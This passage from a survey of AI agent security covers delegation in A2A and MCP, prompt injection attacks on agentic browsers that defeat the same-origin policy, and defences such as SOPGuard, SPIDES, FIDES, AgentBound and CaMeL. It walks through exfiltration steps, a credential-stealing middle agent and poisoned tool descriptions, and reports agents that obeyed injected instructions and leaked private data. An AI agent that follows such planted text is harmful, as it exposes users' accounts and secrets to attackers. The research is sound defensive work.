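
| Connection | Credential | Who the receiver can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Alice to agent A | Alice's login | Alice |
| Agent A to agent B | Agent A's credential | Agent A |
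| Agent B to the calendar | Agent B's credential | Agent B |

A2A has no standard field for identifying the original user. Identity is tied to each connection, so if Alice starts a request, her identity is lost after the first connection. If agent B can read many customers' calendars, the calendar service cannot tell which customer a request is for. Another customer could ask B about Alice's appointments, and B might use its own permission to fetch them, making it a confused deputy.

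Agent B could instead use Alice's token, but the token would identify only Alice and might not show that an agent was involved. The service can't determine from either credential that Alice authorized A and that A brought in B. South calls using Alice's token impersonation and argues for delegation, in which an agent proves what a user has allowed it to do and remains identifiable as an agent.

Agent B can also pause the task and request authorization. Agent A can pass the request up to Alice, and in a longer chain the request may go through several agents. Lotfi and colleagues describe a case in which a malicious B sits between A and another agent, C, that needs a credential. The request reaches Alice through A and appears to come from A, so she can't tell that C needs the credential or that B is involved. If Alice sends her credential back down the chain, B can keep a copy and use it later.

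The A2A specification recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that asked for them. If they must pass through other agents, it recommends binding each credential so that only the requesting agent can use it. Lotfi and colleagues object that the protocol never identifies the requesting agent, so nobody can bind a credential to that agent.

### Proposals for carrying the user's authority

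OAuth already has a method for this called token exchange. An agent sends the authorization server the token it received, along with proof of its own identity, and gets back a new token for the next service. After two exchanges, agent B's token for the calendar might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example",
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-b",
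    "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
  }
}
```

`sub` identifies the person whose authority the token carries, and `aud` identifies the service that should accept it. `scope` limits agent B to reading. The outer `act` identifies B as the agent now acting for Alice, and the inner `act` records that agent A acted before B. The calendar service can therefore refuse a request about anyone else's calendar.

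This is easiest inside one company, where a single authorization server has records of Alice and both agents. In the example, the assistant, the travel agency and the calendar may belong to three organisations, and each would have to accept tokens that depend on another's records. South found that OAuth works well within one organisation's systems but may fall short across several. The white paper also warned that chains of agents lack a clear way to reduce permissions at each step.

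| Proposal | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | A token that can name the user and the agents | IETF standard since 2020; optional in A2A |
| Resource indicators | A token meant for one named service | IETF standard since 2020; part of MCP's rules but optional in A2A |
| DPoP | Proof that the sender holds a private key, so a copied token is useless alone | IETF standard since 2023; optional in A2A |
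| Signed delegation record | The original user and every agent in the chain, carried with the A2A task | Proposed by Lotfi and colleagues in 2026 |
| Agent-SD-JWT | Verifiable Agent Cards that reveal only selected details | Internet-Draft in February 2026 |

*Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), in the last row, addresses a different problem from the other rows. It would help an agent prove who it is without publishing everything on its card, but the card would not show who had authorized a particular task. It is also only an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF.

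The older standards could already solve much of the problem, but a chain of agents loses the user's identity as soon as one agent omits it. Lotfi and colleagues therefore want A2A to define the delegation record instead of leaving it to each developer. Companies have moved faster on payments, where a mistaken delegation directly costs money. According to the Linux Foundation, more than 60 organisations support the Agent Payments Protocol, an addition to A2A that can carry cryptographic evidence of a user's consent to a purchase.

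## 2025–2026: Web browsers with built-in agents and the same-origin policy

An agentic browser puts the agent inside the browser, usually as a chat panel beside the page, whereas MCP and A2A connect agents to outside services. The agent can read websites and, in many products, click and type on them. The browser still enforces the same-origin policy, but the agent can carry data from one origin to another without any script violating that policy.

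Suppose Alice has her bank open in one tab and a forum in another. The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not people, so Alice can copy her balance into a forum post. Her agent can do much the same. It reads the bank's page under her login, keeps the text in its history and can later type it into the forum. Someone who plants a prompt injection in a forum post may be able to make the agent do this. The browser treats the agent's actions as if Alice were reading one page and typing into another.

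### Seven browsers tested

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how far seven products allow this. The two University of Washington researchers ran their tests in January and February 2026 and presented the results that April. They built simple pages about a person called Alice. On one page they wrote that she liked cats, and in a frame inside it, loaded from another origin, that she liked horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame.

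Other tests covered open tabs, hidden text, passwords, chat history and the agent's ability to act. The table shows four of the results, with separate rows for Atlas's two modes.

| Agent | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types into a page when the user asks | Follows instructions written on a page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
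| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

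Four of the seven products (Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet) could both read a frame from another origin and type into a page. A successful prompt injection could therefore bypass the same-origin policy in any of them. Copilot read tabs from other origins freely but could not type into a page, so it had no obvious way to send the data to an attacker.

Some agents could also see more than the user. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, could run its own JavaScript in any page or frame.

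The researchers carried out one complete data theft, on Atlas in Agent Mode:

1. The user opens the attacker's page, which contains a frame from another origin.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
3. The agent reads both the page and the frame. It follows an instruction on the page to type the summary into a form there.
4. The form submits itself to the attacker's server.

The attacker's script only handles a form on its own page, which the same-origin policy allows, and never accesses the frame. Many sensitive sites now block other sites from framing them, or receive no cookies when framed, which limits this version of the attack. But the attack also worked in reverse, with the frame taking data from the page around it. This is more worrying because a malicious advertisement could steal data from the page that displays it.

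An agent could also forge actions on other sites. CSRF tokens would help little, because the agent fills in the site's real form, which already contains the token. Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed part of such an attack on Claude for Chrome, in which the agent followed instructions in a frame from another origin and changed a page. But they had no working prompt injection for it, and the user had to confirm the change.

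Some agents mixed up information from different sites in their memory. When the researchers asked Comet about Alice near the end of the tests, it listed animals from pages they had visited earlier. A fake bank site could plant a false phone number this way without a prompt injection, and the agent might offer it weeks later as the bank's real number.

### What an agent cannot do and what it declines to do

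The tests recorded what each agent did, but an agent may be able to do more. When an agent doesn't take an action, the browser may be withholding the data or the means to act, or the model may have both and decline to use them. An attacker might change the model's response with a better prompt, but no prompt can give the model data that the browser never sends it.

Firefox's restriction was clearly architectural, because when the user clicked a button to summarise a page, Firefox sent the model a visible prompt with the text of the outer page and nothing about its frames. The cause was less clear for Atlas outside Agent Mode. Its summaries sometimes included text from frames in early trials but consistently omitted it later, so the model may still have been receiving that text but not using it.

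Gemini, Claude and Comet could have followed the instructions on the test page, but their models refused. The researchers had tried only a crude injection, and they warned that a better one might succeed. They concluded that in these products the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The University of Washington later reported that Perplexity had also declined it and that Anthropic and Firefox had not replied. OpenAI's objection was partly fair, since the theft on Atlas used a simplified injection, but tests published that June made it much less convincing.

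### Trail of Bits and the return of old attacks

The security company Trail of Bits had reached a similar conclusion in January 2026, after breaking into several agentic browsers. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides such a browser into four trust zones: the agent's chat context, the outside servers that run the model, the websites where the user has private data, and the rest of the internet. Each of the agent's tools can move data between zones, and the company sorted the unsafe movements into four classes.

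| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted text enters the chat context | The agent reads a malicious PDF |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a website enters the chat context | The agent opens the user's account page |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the chat context changes the user's state on a website or in the browser | The agent logs the user in to an account |
| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat context leaves in a request | The agent opens an address containing the user's name |

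The classes are most dangerous in combination. INJECTION alone can make the agent give false answers. Adding CTX_OUT also lets an attacker steal the conversation, and adding CTX_IN gives the attacker access to any site where the user is logged in. Together, the three are Willison's "lethal trifecta" in a browser. Trail of Bits likened the attack that combines all three to CSRF, because the browsers attached the user's cookies to requests that the agent made on an attacker's instructions. Another attack combined INJECTION with REV_CTX_IN. A page made the agent log the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information.

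The affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a company agree on when to publish a flaw, so Trail of Bits named no products. Readers therefore cannot tell which browsers were affected or whether the vendors have since fixed the flaws.

Its main recommendation was to extend the same-origin policy to the agent. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the chat. With no origins on the list, the agent could make requests freely. With one, it could contact only that origin, and with two or more it could make no requests, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model.

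This would stop most transfers between sites, but it would also prevent an agent from comparing prices at two shops and buying from the cheaper one. It would not stop every theft. In one of the company's own attacks, a malicious Instagram message made the agent collect the user's private information from Instagram. If the agent could reply there, it could send the information to the attacker without involving a second origin.

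Ordinary browser flaws add to the risk. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers were weeks or months behind on security updates for Chromium, the code they share with Chrome. These delays matter because an attacker who uses a browser bug to take over a web page's process may then be able to send the agent forged instructions. Lee, Keum and colleagues showed in *Site Isolation is Dead* that this was possible in the two agentic browsers and seven extensions they tested.

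### A same-origin policy for the agent

In June 2026, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues) proposed a more flexible rule. The agent may write data from one origin into a page from another only if the user approves. An approved transfer counts as the user's own action, like copying and pasting.

They first measured how often existing browsers broke this rule. In each test, the agent handled private information on one page, such as a bank account or an email, and then visited a page where an attacker had planted instructions. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the information the attacker wanted. Atlas did so in 99 of 150 runs, totaled across all pairs of sites. Comet had refused the crude injection in the Washington tests, but here it leaked data with all three language models the researchers tried. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro, it leaked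 in all 30 runs on imitation Google Forms pages. These results support Roesner and Kohlbrenner's warning about relying on the model's refusals.

BrowserOS, an open-source browser, could also break the same-origin policy without an attacker. The researchers put a page of private data in a frame and asked the agent to summarise everything on the page into a text box. The agent copied the private data every time. The researchers designed this setup to produce a leak, and they saw no accidental leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other.

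Wang and colleagues then built SOPGuard, a version of their rule for BrowserOS. Suppose the agent reads Alice's balance at `bank.example`, works out how much she can spend, and starts typing the figure into `forum.example`:

1. When the agent reads the bank's page, SOPGuard labels the text with the bank's origin.
2. When the agent works out the figure, SOPGuard asks the model which earlier data it used and gives the figure the same label.
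3. Before the agent types, SOPGuard compares the label with the forum's origin.
4. The origins differ, so a dialog shows both of them and asks Alice to approve or deny the transfer.

This is close to Netscape's data tainting, including the dialog. SOPGuard's labels would also spread too far if it gave every new piece of text the labels of everything in the agent's history. SOPGuard avoids most of the resulting false alarms by asking the model which data it used. With the two strongest models, the average overlap between SOPGuard's labels and human judgements was at least 0.955, where 1 is perfect agreement.

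SOPGuard reduced violations in the main tests to zero, at little measured cost:

| Measure, using GPT-5.4 | BrowserOS | With SOPGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Score on Mind2Web, a set of general web tasks | 0.328 | 0.324 |
| Score on WebArena-Infinity Hard | 0.220 | 0.212 |
| Score on REAL | 0.156 | 0.167 |
| Average time per Mind2Web task | 132.4 seconds | 135.1 seconds |

None of the differences in task scores was statistically significant. Across all benchmarks and models, tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the extra model calls also cost money.

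The figure of zero violations does not show how often people would approve a theft by mistake, because the researchers do not count a transfer that the user approves as a violation. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier studies in which users missed warnings or grew tired of them. SOPGuard also relies on a model that the attacker is trying to deceive. When Wang and colleagues wrote injections to make the model output the wrong source, a few more attacks succeeded, but the attacker needed many more attempts.

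### Where origins are the wrong boundary

Zverev, Kim and colleagues argued in *SPIDES* in October 2026 that restoring the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary for a safe agent. On a shop's page, an agent could copy a customer's card details into a public review without the data leaving that origin. A user may also have good reason to want an agent to move data across origins, such as copying laptop specifications from several shops into a notes app.

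The researchers built 28 linked websites to test this, with 56 attacks and 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required moving data between origins. Depending on the model, 53.2% to 73.2% of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard. These figures assume the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the model's output whenever the model has read untrusted text. They also include attacks within one origin, which SOPGuard is not designed to stop. They are therefore a poor guide to how often real attacks would succeed, but they show how much SOPGuard leaves to the model.

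The alternative, SPIDES, uses labels for individual parts of a page. The user lists the sites they trust, and those sites mark which text comes from strangers and who may receive private data. The browser hides marked text from the agent until it is needed and asks the user before any action that would break the rules. SPIDES blocked every attack and completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks.

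However, SPIDES relies on websites to add the labels, and it treats unlabelled text on a trusted site as both trustworthy and public. If a shop on the user's list had added no labels, its customer reviews could still influence the agent, and the saved card details would have no protection. The record of Content Security Policy suggests that many sites would add labels late, badly or not at all.

### What Google changed in Chrome

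Before any of these studies appeared, Google had announced its own limits on where an agent could act. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of origins for each task. The agent may read from origins on the first list, and may read, click and type on those on the second. If someone asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, Chrome might let it read the recipe site and use a supermarket's site, but block it from their bank's site. Chrome does not show the model frames from origins that are on neither list.

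A separate component decides which origins are relevant. It never reads web pages, so a page cannot inject instructions into it directly. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only a description of each proposed action and checks that the action serves the user's goal. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and it is designed to ask before the agent makes a purchase or sends a message.

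These limits reduce the number of sites an attack can reach, but data may still flow from any readable origin to any writable one. A malicious product review could therefore affect a shopping task on the sites the task needs.

Google began with a simpler version that kept only the list of origins where the agent could both read and act. About two months after the announcement, Gemini still read frames from other origins in the Washington tests. Chrome may have classified those frames as relevant because the researchers were asking about the page that contained them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome determined relevance or how well that process would withstand malicious input.

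Other vendors had taken different precautions by then. Anthropic blocked Claude for Chrome from sensitive sites such as banks and displayed a "high risk" warning when users let the extension act without asking. None of these limits on websites protects against hostile software inside the browser. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in September that malicious extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude's extension.

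### WebMCP

An agent that clicks through a page has to guess what each button does, and the browser often can't tell whether a click will open a link or delete an account. WebMCP lets a page offer the agent named tools instead. Despite the name, it is separate from MCP, and its tools run in the page, which must be open in a browser. According to a W3C Community Group, a site can define simple tools in its HTML forms and more complex ones in JavaScript, for example:

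```
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: 'search_flights',
  description: 'Find flights between two cities',
  // inputs and code go here
}, {
  exposedTo: ['https://partner.example']
});
```

The last part is an allowlist. By default, a page from another origin cannot see or call the tool, even if one page is embedded in the other. The airline makes an exception for one partner. Google (2026) advises websites to share tools, even read-only ones, only with origins they would trust with the same data, because a tool that lists a customer's favourite products reveals something about that customer.

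WebMCP is still experimental. A W3C community group on machine learning is developing it, and such groups can publish drafts but not official W3C standards. Chrome 146 included it behind a testing flag, according to the developer Hemanth. By September 2026, Google was running an origin trial, in which websites can sign up to test an unfinished feature with real visitors.

Google also asks sites to label their tools with hints. One hint marks results that contain untrusted text, such as customer comments. Another marks actions with serious consequences, such as a payment, so that the browser can ask the user first. A third marks read-only tools, which change nothing. As with MCP's tool annotations, the developer supplies these hints, so a dishonest site can mark a harmful tool as read-only.

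In separate guidance for agent developers, Google (2026) warns of poisoned tool descriptions and of malicious comments in an honest site's results. It tells developers to limit the agent to origins relevant to the task, reject very long results and ask the user to confirm actions where necessary. However, it tells them to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or hint clearly indicates otherwise. An agent that followed this advice literally would believe a dishonest site's claim that its tool changes nothing.

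A tool can also collect too much data without any hidden instruction. W3C's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of slides from November 2025, gives the example of a clothing shop whose search tool asks for the customer's age, location and pregnancy status as well as their size. A helpful agent might fill in all of these from what it knows about the user. The same-origin policy would not prevent this, because the information comes from the agent's memory and not from another site's page.

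## 2025–2026: Proposals to give agents origins, permissions and data labels

SOPGuard and SPIDES restrict agents inside a browser, where every page has an origin. An MCP tool call has no equivalent. To address this, researchers and companies have proposed treating tools as origins, limiting what each server's program can access, letting websites publish rules for visiting agents, and attaching labels to data.

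### Tools as origins

In *Agent Guardrails and Controls* (January 2026), Carpene and Rosenzweig, two security engineers at the payments company Block, proposed a rule modelled on CORS. They compare the language model to an untrusted web page, the agent's software to the browser, and MCP servers to websites. In their design, an origin is the list of tools the agent has called since the user last spoke, because any of those tools may have returned text that the model is now following.

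Suppose Alice asks for a summary of her email:

1. The model requests `read_email`. No tool has run since Alice's message, so the agent's software makes the call and adds `read_email` to the list.
2. One email contains an instruction to run a command on Alice's computer, and the model requests a tool that runs commands.
3. The software finds `read_email` on the list and treats the new request as cross-origin. No rule allows this combination, so the software stops or asks Alice.
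4. Alice's next message clears the list.

The software also deletes old tool results from the model's context when Alice sends that message. Otherwise an email could contain an instruction to wait for her message and run the command then, when the list is empty. As a result, the agent sometimes has to fetch the same email twice. The engineers admit that an injection could still succeed if it gets the model to repeat the instruction in its own reply, because the software keeps the model's replies.

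They overstate CORS's protection by crediting it with stopping most CSRF, since CORS still lets simple requests through. Block's rule is stricter than CORS because it stops any unapproved call before it runs, as a failed preflight does.

Under CORS, the website that receives a request decides which origins to admit. Block's post gives this job to the agent's software, which must apply fixed rules without consulting the model. The post doesn't explain who would write those rules, a serious gap because ordinary tasks combine tools. Even reading an invitation and adding it to a calendar is a cross-origin call. Approving every such pair of tools would give users a steady stream of dialogs, while a generous list of permitted pairs would repeat the mistake of CORS wildcards.

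The example also seems to allow repeated calls to the same tool. If so, the rule would offer little protection when a tool fetches web pages, because an agent could use that tool both to read a hostile page and to send data to the attacker. Carpene and Rosenzweig promised benchmark results for goose, Block's open-source agent, but their post contains none.

### Declared permissions for MCP servers

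AgentBound limits what a server's program can do, whatever requests the model sends. Its permissions, which Bühler and colleagues adapted from Android's, include reading files and making outgoing network connections. Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the permissions the server needs. The user then specifies details, such as which folder or web address the server can access. AgentBound runs the unmodified server in a container, an isolated environment where it can access only what the user approved.

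In the researchers' example, an agent writes documentation for a software project, using one server for files and another for web pages. The user lets the first server read the code and write to the README, and lets the second contact a documentation site. A poisoned tool description contains instructions to blank every file the model reads and send the contents to `malicious.org`. Even if the model follows them, the container blocks changes to the code and the connection to `malicious.org`. The attack could still damage the README, because the task requires write access to it.

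Few developers would write manifests by hand, so the researchers built a tool to draft them. One language model reads a server's code and produces five drafts, and a stronger model merges them. The researchers ran the tool twice on 296 popular servers, once with their own list of permissions and once with Android's, at a total cost of $99.25.

The 80.9% accuracy given in the paper's abstract is based on only 21 servers. The researchers asked the developers of 96 servers to check their manifests, and 74% never replied. Of those who did, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it, and four were still discussing it and are not counted in the figure.

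In a second test, two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers themselves. The tool agreed with them on 787 of 816 permission decisions, or 96.5%. This figure overstates the tool's accuracy, because a typical server needs only a few permissions and most of the agreement is about ones it doesn't need. The tool's whole manifest matched the researchers' for 28 of the 48 servers.

Enforcement adds little delay. The container added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to server startup, and less than a millisecond on average to operations such as reading a file.

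The container blocked a malicious map server from contacting an undeclared address. But it could not stop a clock server whose description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers whenever it used another server's wallet tool, because neither the clock server nor the wallet server exceeded its permissions. The map server's manifest came from the harmless original version. An attacker who wrote the manifest could declare the extra address and hope the user approved it.

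AgentBound has to do better than Content Security Policy, whose allowlists failed partly because approving a domain approved every file on it. AgentBound works without changes to existing servers, but its network rule is also coarse. The container converts each approved host name to a numerical address at startup, and unrelated websites can share one address. According to the generated manifests, 83.1% of servers need outgoing network access and 74.1% need to read files, so the protection for most servers depends on how narrowly the user chooses the folders and addresses.

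### Rules that websites publish for agents

Websites have their own reasons to restrict agents. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose that a site publish its rules in a file called `agent-permissions.json`. Many sites now block all automated visitors because they have no standard way to tell an agent which actions are welcome. An airline might publish this rule:

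```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#confirm-booking",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
}
```

The selector identifies a button on the page, and the last line requires a person's approval. Suppose Alice's agent is about to click that button to book a flight. If the agent's developer uses the team's Python library, the agent's software can find the rule and hold the click until Alice confirms, but if the developer ignores the file, the click goes through without her approval.

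A site can also add guidelines in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending direct messages to other users. The model has to interpret these, so a malicious site could use them for prompt injection. Marro and colleagues tell developers to treat the whole file as untrusted input.

The proposal omits enforcement because many small sites could not operate it. The team expects agent developers to comply so that sites have less reason to block their agents. The model is `robots.txt`, a file that sites have used since 1994 to tell web crawlers which pages to avoid. The big search engines generally obey it, but companies that collect data in bulk often don't. The team has built its library and a tool that generates the proposed file, but gives no figures on how many sites or agents use them.

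Voluntary declarations worked badly in an earlier web standard, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the W3C completed in 2002. P3P let a site summarise its privacy practices in short codes. Internet Explorer used these codes to decide whether to accept some cookies, but it could not check whether the codes were true.

Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected these summaries from 33,139 websites for *Token Attempt* (2010) and found errors in 11,176, about a third. Thousands of sites used the same invalid summary, which people had recommended as a way to stop Internet Explorer from blocking cookies. With the browser's default settings, 98% of the invalid summaries left the site's cookies unblocked. The study looked for invalid or contradictory codes, so it could not count sites that described their practices falsely in the correct format.

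P3P is only partly comparable to `agent-permissions.json`. P3P failed because sites benefited from making false statements about themselves. An airline that asks agents to get approval before booking is making a request, which cannot be false in the same way. Agent developers have an incentive to ignore such requests, because their product looks better if it finishes a task that a more compliant competitor abandons. P3P is a closer precedent for MCP's tool annotations, which also depend on providers describing their own tools honestly.

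### One secret and its labels

Unlike these rules, information flow control tracks data after a tool has returned it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built by a team at Microsoft that gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether an untrusted source could have influenced the data, and the other records who may read it. When the model combines data, the result is untrusted if any input was, and only people who may read every input may read the result.

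Suppose Alice asks a simple agent with these labels to summarise two emails. One is from a shop and contains a password-reset link. The other is from Mallory, an attacker.

| Data | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | Yes | Anyone |
| The shop's email | No | Alice and the shop |
| Mallory's email | No | Alice and Mallory |
| Everything in the model's context | No | Alice |

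1. The email tool returns both messages with their labels.
2. Mallory's email tells the model to forward the reset link, and the model requests a message to Mallory.
3. The agent's software gives the request the combined label in the last row.
4. The software checks two policies. One forbids important actions when the context contains untrusted data, and the other forbids sending data to anyone who isn't a permitted reader. The request breaks both, so the software blocks the message.

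If the labels are correct, the software would block the message however cleverly Mallory wrote the instruction. It doesn't have to recognise Mallory's email as an attack.

Now suppose Alice asks the agent to write to the shop about its opening hours. The software blocks this message too, even though it contains no secret, because it comes from the same context and the shop is not a permitted reader of Mallory's email. Each extra email can remove readers from the combined label but never add any, and the context stays untrusted. Netscape's signed scripts lost their privileges through a similar intersection, and its tainting system also tended to restrict more and more. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this problem "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up carrying every label and the labels become useless.

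Costa and colleagues tested agents on AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Against a basic agent using GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. With labels and policies, none succeeded, but the agent's completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack. The rate for travel tasks hardly fell, because many of them used tools that the policies allowed even after the agent had read untrusted data.

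FIDES does not try to stop leaks through implicit flows. For example, if an agent calls a tool only when a private email contains a certain word, anyone who sees the call learns that the email contains that word. Such flows defeated Netscape's tainting, but Costa and colleagues chose not to block them because doing so would forbid too many legitimate calls.

### Labels on tools instead of data

Labelling every email and file is a lot of work, so SAMOS, a system for MCP, labels each tool instead (Ntousakis, 2026, *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*). It routes every tool call through a gateway between the host and its servers. A developer or administrator marks each tool's sources and destinations as high or low confidentiality, and the gateway keeps one confidentiality level for the whole session.

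The thesis tests this on a published attack against GitHub's MCP server. A user asks an agent to deal with the issues (problem reports) in a public code repository. In one issue, an attacker has written instructions for the agent to read the owner's private repositories and describe them in a public file. When the agent reads the issue, SAMOS marks the session as low confidentiality. The agent then tries to open a private repository, and the gateway blocks the request.

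This stops the leak before the agent has seen anything private, but it could also stop a developer who needs private code to fix a public bug. A more basic problem is that GitHub's file-reading tool opens both public and private repositories, so no single label fits it. Ntousakis suggests either changing the tool to report each repository's confidentiality or splitting it in two. The thesis has only this case study and no benchmark, so it doesn't show how many ordinary tasks SAMOS would block.

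### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

FIDES reduces the loss of completed tasks by hiding untrusted data from the model that plans the work. Suppose Alice wants a summary of three emails sent to a colleague:

1. FIDES stores the emails under a name such as `#read_emails_0#`. The planning model sees the name but not the text.
2. The planning model asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise whatever is stored under that name.
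3. FIDES stores the summary under another name, with the labels of the original emails.
4. The planning model requests a message to the colleague containing the stored summary. FIDES inserts the text and checks its labels before sending.

An injection in an email might corrupt the summary, but it cannot change which recipient the planning model selects. Willison described the underlying idea in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern.

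This is harder when the next step depends on what an email says. To find out whether a message proposes a meeting, the planning model can get a yes-or-no answer, which is too short to contain an instruction. For a request such as "do the jobs on this list", it has to read the stored text and take on its untrusted label.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, is stricter. The model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and the plan cannot depend on what the tools later return (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). CaMeL also checks each tool call against the origin of its data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that this adds protection that an isolated environment such as a container lacks. With a container alone, if email is permitted, an injected instruction can still send a secret in a plausible-looking message.

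### How many tasks agents still complete

Kolluri and colleagues argued that earlier tests had exaggerated how much labels hinder agents. In those tests, agents that used labels could never ask for help, yet they were compared with unprotected agents that, in practice, would need a person to approve their important actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted how many AgentDojo tasks each agent completed with and without approvals.

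Prudentia is a version of FIDES that tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that it can avoid breaking them. It can ask the user to vouch for a whole email instead of approving each resulting action. If an email lists ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. However, a user who vouches for an email without noticing a prompt injection in it also marks the injection as trusted.

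| Agent, using GPT-5 | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Average approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, with approval for every important action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed as many tasks without any approvals as the basic agent did with unlimited ones. Its own completion rate was 7.3 percentage points lower without approvals than with unlimited ones. With the simplest use of labels, the loss was 28.9 points, so most of the improvement comes from better planning around the labels.

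These results depend on a capable model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia completed only 42.5% of tasks without approvals, fewer than FIDES. It also cost roughly four to ten times as much to run as the basic agent with labels, though the researchers had not tried to reduce the cost. The task-completion tests contained no attacks and assumed a person would approve every legitimate request. The researchers also supplied the labels and policies, but in real use somebody would have to label every data source correctly. Prudentia treats tool descriptions as trusted, so it does not defend against poisoned ones.

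Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) try to recover more tasks in a different way. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, they have the model write programs in Haskell, a language that can reject a forbidden action before the program runs. They report that their agent completes more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) aims to limit the spread of labels. FIDES assumes that everything the model reads affects what it writes. Sightline instead examines the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much it draws on each part of its input, and drops the labels of inputs that the output did not use. SOPGuard gets similar information by asking the model which inputs it used.

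On AgentDojo, with an agent running on the small model Qwen3-8B, Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, and none of the 34 attack calls in the test got past a policy like the one in FIDES. But Sightline replaces a fixed rule with a statistical one, which the researchers set to miss, on average, at most 5% of the inputs that mattered. This limit holds only if new calls resemble the ones they used to set it, and an attacker would try to write text that makes them differ. The test counted labels, so it does not show how many more tasks an agent would complete.

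### From prototypes to protocols and products

None of these designs is known to appear in a released protocol specification or a mainstream product. SAMOS has come closest to entering a specification. In May 2026, Ntousakis reported that developers had submitted pull requests (proposed changes) to add similar annotations to MCP, but these take effect only if the maintainers accept them.

Developers can already experiment with some of the other proposals. Microsoft's researchers have published a FIDES tutorial with working code, and Marro and colleagues have released their library and generator. AgentBound exists as research software. When Carpene and Rosenzweig described Block's rule, it was a design with a prototype under way. The closest equivalent in a product people use is Chrome's restriction of its agent to certain origins, which does not label data.

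## 2025–2026: Who writes and enforces the agent standards

A design such as FIDES protects people by default only after somebody writes it into a specification or builds it into a widely used product. The main agent specifications come from two open projects at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software. The IETF, the W3C and the US government are at an earlier stage and have so far published nothing binding on agents.

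### Who controls MCP and A2A

The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025, and Anthropic donated MCP to it. Nalley (2026), who works at Amazon Web Services and chairs the governing board, describes the foundation's structure in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. Each of the eight Platinum members, the top tier, has one representative on a Technical Committee that reviews proposals for new projects. Seven working groups study subjects such as security and identity. The foundation's *Governing Board* page lists a treasurer from Google and a member from OpenAI. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reports 190 member organisations in May.

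These companies fund the foundation and set its direction, but MCP's maintainers decide what goes into the protocol. They have worked under formal rules since July 2025, when the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog announced the rules. Six Core Maintainers and two Lead Maintainers vote on changes. The project gives these seats to individuals instead of companies, partly to prevent any one organisation from taking control of it.

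Anthropic still has a strong position in the Model Context Protocol's governance. The two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both worked at Anthropic when the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog announced Delimarsky's promotion in April. Under the governance rules, the Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. Only they can propose changes to the rules, though two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the Linux Foundation's project company must approve any change.

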